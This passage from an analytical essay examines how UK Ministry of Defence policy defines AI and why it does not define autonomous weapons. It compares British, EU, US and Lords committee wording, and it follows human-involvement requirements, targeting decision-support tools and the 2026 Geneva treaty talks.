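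Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question either. MIT Horizon's *How AI Works*, an introductory guide, divides today's AI systems into rule-based and machine learning, so it would count the rule set as AI. The EU departs from that tradition by excluding purely human-written rules, though this has the practical benefit of keeping much ordinary software outside the law's scope.

### Why a law needs a tighter definition

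A strategy sets out where an organisation should put its effort, and little goes wrong if a reader is unsure whether a borderline program counts as AI. Under the investment regulations, however, a takeover that should have been reported is void if the buyer completes it without approval, and the buyer may face a fine or prosecution. Companies and their lawyers therefore need to know beforehand whether the regulations cover them.

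When the UK government consulted on new regulations in 2025, it asked whether the drafts were clear enough for businesses to "self-assess" their duty to report. Its response to the consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), reports that 39 per cent of the 36 respondents who used the online portal were law firms. The AI schedule drew 25 responses, and some respondents thought that even the new draft would catch routine, low-risk business.

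The draft moved the UK's definition closer to the OECD's. *Navigating the proposed NSIA reforms* (Nathdwarawala, 2025) quotes it as covering a "machine-based system" that "can infer how to generate predictions, digital content, recommendations, decisions" or similar outputs from its input. It no longer mentions cognitive abilities. Nathdwarawala, a lawyer, considers the draft narrower than the current definition. That is doubtful on the wording alone, because the draft drops the requirement to perceive an environment and adds digital content. The narrowing comes instead from the list of activities. The original proposal removed companies that only use consumer AI as an internal tool, and in March 2026 the government promised to go further and focus on companies that create or modify AI systems. It also plans to exclude routine use of AI licensed from other suppliers.

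The existing AI schedule was still in force when the government responded. *The Procurement Act 2023 (Consequential and Other Amendments) Regulations 2025* had amended the investment regulations, but the change was to the meaning of "government" in the schedule on critical suppliers. Ministers intended to put the new AI schedule before Parliament later in 2026. Once it takes effect, it will replace the legal definition that JSP 936 commends for its clarity.

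The reform also shows that a legal definition of AI gets much of its precision from the conditions around it. JSP 936 relies on surrounding conditions too, in its lists of what is in and out of scope, but the MoD labels those examples "non-definitive". This is an odd choice in a directive, which sets out what staff "must" do and so resembles a law more than a strategy. It is defensible because the people under the directive work for the organisation that wrote it and have much more room for error than a company planning a takeover. A project team in doubt can ask the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit for direction on the policy, or the Defence AI Centre for technical guidance, and the MoD allows teams to adapt requirements that they cannot meet.

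### Thresholds for advanced models

Some laws avoid part of the problem by setting a numerical threshold for the most advanced models, in addition to defining AI. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so these thresholds are far easier to apply than terms like "intelligence" or "infers". Some respondents to the British consultation asked for a computing threshold for the same reason. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it does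 not indicate how the model will be used. An image classifier that picks out targets for a weapon could fall far below both thresholds, so a computing threshold could not replace a broad definition in a defence ministry's rules.

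## Autonomous weapons: a policy without a definition

The MoD has a policy on autonomous weapons but no official definition of them. The term commonly means weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The companion policy requires human involvement appropriate to the circumstances in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, and the MoD itself judges what is appropriate.

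### The 2022 position

In the main text of the companion policy, the UK Ministry of Defence says it does "not rule out incorporating AI within weapon systems". It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time human supervision would satisfy this requirement, but so could "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". Someone could therefore decide beforehand where, when and at what a weapon may fire, and take no part in individual shots.

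Annex C, on lethal autonomous weapons, is stricter. In it, the MoD says the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The MoD opposes systems that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle, because it believes their use could not comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

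The MoD doesn't define "fully autonomous". The closest it comes is just before it denies having such weapons, when it refers to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. If that is what the term means, the denial is almost circular, because a weapon with appropriate human involvement is not fully autonomous and the MoD decides what is appropriate. The UK could field a weapon that chose and attacked targets by itself for hours and still truthfully say that it had no fully autonomous weapons, as long as the MoD considered the human involvement appropriate.

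### Human involvement in practice

The MoD's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Near sea level that is about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a crew that detects a missile 34 kilometres away has 20 seconds. The defences must identify the missile, aim, fire and perhaps fire again in that time. Waiting for an officer to approve each shot would use much of it, and the MoD argues that compulsory real-time supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint".

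People then have to exercise their judgement earlier. Officers could decide when to switch on the automatic mode and set limits on the speed, height and direction of anything it may shoot at. The system would then identify, select and attack targets without further human input.

Royal Navy ships have long carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down missiles automatically. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that people disagree about whether to call some military systems "automated" or "autonomous".

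The example also favours the MoD, because very little that flies at a warship at that speed is civilian. In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of target and more settings. Limits set beforehand offer much less protection in a town, where an ammunition truck may look like a delivery van.

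The UK Government accepted in February 2024 that a fast air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in "a complex urban environment". It also explained that the "context" in the phrase includes the system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks of its behaviour. It said "human involvement" means all the points at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit the system, including tests and training before use, monitoring during use and investigations afterwards.

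There is a good case for counting decisions made before a battle, because an engineer who limits what a weapon can attack may have more influence on the outcome than an operator with two seconds to press a button. But the government set no minimum for any stage. *Killing By Code*, a briefing by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, calls the requirement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That goes too far, since the MoD's ethical principles forbid the use of any AI system without clear lines of responsibility. Without a minimum, though, outsiders cannot easily show that a particular weapon breaks the policy.

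The MoD also relies on legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, for example, might be approved for use at sea but not in a city. Weapons that keep learning are harder to review because they change after approval. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to demonstrate that its reviews could handle such weapons and to set thresholds for reviewing them again.

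### The withdrawn definition

The MoD used to have a definition. According to Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the same Lords committee, the MoD's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined fully autonomous weapons as machines that could understand higher-level intent and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. A gun that shot down missiles automatically fell far short of this standard. No weapon of the time could understand what a commander wanted to achieve, so by that standard the UK had no autonomous weapons.

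An earlier Lords committee, on AI in general, criticised this definition in April 2018. It said the MoD was clearly out of step with most other governments and that this would limit Britain's part in international discussions. It asked for a new definition, closer to those of other countries, within eight months. The government kept the definition at first, but the MoD later withdrew the whole doctrine.

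Watts argues that people define terms such as autonomy to suit their own interests. The 2017 definition fits that argument well, because it let the UK oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it had or was likely to build soon. The definition would suit the UK less well today, because language models can act on loosely worded instructions, and a drone that carried one might meet at least part of it.

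### The refusal of 2024

The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems proposed two replacement definitions in December 2023. A "fully" autonomous weapon could, once activated, find, choose and attack targets with "lethal force" without further action by its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying or engaging targets. The committee saw "no good reason" for the UK not to have a flexible definition when other states did.

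The government replied that it did not intend to adopt any official definition "at this time". It gave several reasons, each of which depends on a disputable premise.

The government argued that an official definition would encourage a ban, because participants in the international debate tend to treat any such definition as the starting point for a treaty prohibiting certain weapons. It considered this a threat to British defence, particularly with Russia at war in Ukraine. The committee, however, thought the lack of a definition made it harder for the UK to take a full part in the debate.

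The United States has had an official definition of autonomous weapons since 2012, yet *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it was expected to oppose even the start of negotiations on a binding treaty. A definition therefore doesn't commit a government to a ban. Supporters of a treaty could still quote a British definition in their own drafts, so the UK government's worry has some basis, but it is a weak reason for having no definition at home.

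The government maintained that existing law is enough because international humanitarian law already prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, disagrees. He wants specific bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. International humanitarian law has no express rule on either, and the two sides differ over whether its general principles make such rules unnecessary.

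Even if the government is right, its argument is against a new law, not against a definition. In Annex C, the MoD says it is "key" to set out the characteristics that would make it impossible for a system to comply with the law. A list of those characteristics would in effect define a class of prohibited weapons.

The committee's definitions depend on what a weapon can do, regardless of the controls its users apply. The government objected that a ban based on them could catch "even systems prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice". This is the government's best argument, since it would be odd to prohibit a ship's gun whose automatic mode is permanently locked.

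But a lock may be only a software setting, which a navy under attack could change in minutes, so potential matters. The committee also proposed a definition, not a ban, as the government acknowledged, and any rules that used the definition could take account of the controls. The MoD's own definition of AI also includes potential, since it covers technologies that "may enable" machines to perform tasks.

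The government expected adversaries to use legal instruments to restrict British research while they pursued unsafe weapons themselves. This is a reason to be careful about which agreements to sign, but it has little bearing on whether the MoD should settle what its own staff mean by a term.

The MoD's broad definition of AI and its lack of a definition for autonomous weapons are more consistent than they first appear. A broad definition of AI brings more software under the MoD's own checks, whereas a definition of autonomous weapons could give others grounds to rule out a weapon before those checks begin. The MoD is much more comfortable with definitions that only it applies.

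### The American alternative

The US policy on autonomy in weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the directive, which the Pentagon reissued on 25 January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

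"Appropriate" is no more precise than the MoD's "context-appropriate", but the American policy does establish which weapons need attention before anyone asks how much judgement is appropriate. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. The Pentagon thus calls a ship's automatic missile defence autonomous and still lets the navy use it, whereas the British government feared that a definition would prevent such use.

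JSP 936 gives MoD staff a working description of autonomous systems, but that description does not define autonomous weapons. It distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by whether the machine chooses among courses of action, whereas the Pentagon asks whether a person intervenes.

The table shows how each test applies to a ship's gun that fires at missiles according to fixed rules once officers have switched it to automatic mode. The verdicts are analysis, not official rulings.

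| Wording | Main test | Is the gun autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| MoD doctrine, 2017 (withdrawn) | Understands higher-level intent | No |
| Companion policy, 2022 | Lacks context-appropriate human involvement | Not fully, if the officers' settings are enough |
| Lords committee, 2023 | Can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force | Probably fully autonomous |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Can select and engage targets without further intervention | Yes, but under supervision |
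| JSP 936 | Chooses among courses of action | Probably not; it is automated |

There is some doubt about whether the Lords' definition covers a gun that fires at missiles, because the definition refers to "lethal force" and a missile has nobody aboard. But the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the same gun could fire at a crewed aircraft.

### The ethics panel

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts and officials, helped the MoD write its ethical principles. But Annex B of the companion policy states that the panel "has not been involved" in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the most contentious part of the MoD's policy. The panel had met three times by then, and one of its members was a well-informed critic, Richard Moyes, whose organisation, Article 36, campaigns for rules on such weapons.

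In 2024 the government nevertheless said the panel was one of the ways it learned about different views on autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK (2023) had obtained some of the panel's papers under freedom of information law. The papers showed independent members repeatedly asking for openness, while the MoD refused to publish minutes.

The MoD has since published some of the panel's minutes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record the panel's eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, its first since February. By then the panel's work extended to the use of force. Members discussed a planned update of the 2022 policy and asked for more emphasis on ways for people to disagree with a machine. They suggested clearer definitions of AI to prevent "AI washing", the practice of selling ordinary software as AI. They also asked to meet more often.

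Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the MoD replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group in 2026, and concludes that the department prefers experts to ethics. The change of name is weak evidence for that, because the old panel also consisted largely of experts. It matters more whether the new group is allowed to examine weapons policy and publish its advice.

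### Software that recommends targets

At the December 2025 meeting Alex Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described decision support systems, which every definition in the table leaves out. These systems analyse large amounts of data and may recommend targets, but a person decides whether to attack. If the software misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, the mistake causes harm only if someone accepts it and acts on it. Blanchard therefore thought that safeguards should concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

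The British Army's ASGARD project is a network of this sort. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* describes it as a way to "vastly increase the speed" of lethal strikes, and cites a reporter who said the prototype used "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools". An officer who approves a list of recommendations in a few seconds satisfies a requirement for human approval, but may exercise less judgement than one who spent an hour setting the limits of an automatic gun. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends faster procedures and changes in who may authorise strikes, along with robust legal and ethical safeguards.

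In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on targeting plans described as "autonomous by default, human by exception". This contrasts sharply with the companion policy, where the MoD calls teams of humans and machines its "default approach". The slogan alone doesn't establish a breach of the policy. It could refer to sorting sensor data or to attacks without individual approval, and the policy allows even such attacks if people have set suitable limits.

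Barrientos reports in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that Al Carns, as armed forces minister, suggested there might be exceptional circumstances for removing humans from targeting decisions. The MoD had already described one such circumstance in 2022, the ship under hypersonic attack, so the remark may not be the reversal it sounds like. Here too, a definition would make it much easier to tell whether ministers were changing the policy or restating it.

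### The talks in Geneva

The MoD prefers to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiations based on that work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

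On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting, notes that France, Germany and Italy joined the call but the UK did not.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to begin negotiations. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters then repeatedly weakened the text to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then simply an instrument. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30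 a.m. on 21 November.

The parties finally agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Britain's part in the closed sessions is less clear. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short digest of a Guardian report, lists the UK with France and Germany among the states that resisted being bound. That fits the British position of 2024 but is hard to reconcile with French and German support for a mandate in October. The digest is therefore weak evidence of what British diplomats did.

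The outcome weakens the government's main reason for refusing a definition, because the consensus rule lets Britain veto a ban in this forum whatever definition it has adopted. Russia showed how effective a single objection can be. Russia also prevented negotiations on a treaty rather than using one to restrict British research, which contradicts part of the government's last argument.

The worry makes more sense if supporters of a ban leave the convention, as Løvold expects. After talks within the convention had produced only partial limits on anti-personnel mines, states agreed a treaty against them outside it in 1997, and Britain joined. Britain would have no veto in such a forum, and other states could adopt a British definition for a ban that Britain opposed.
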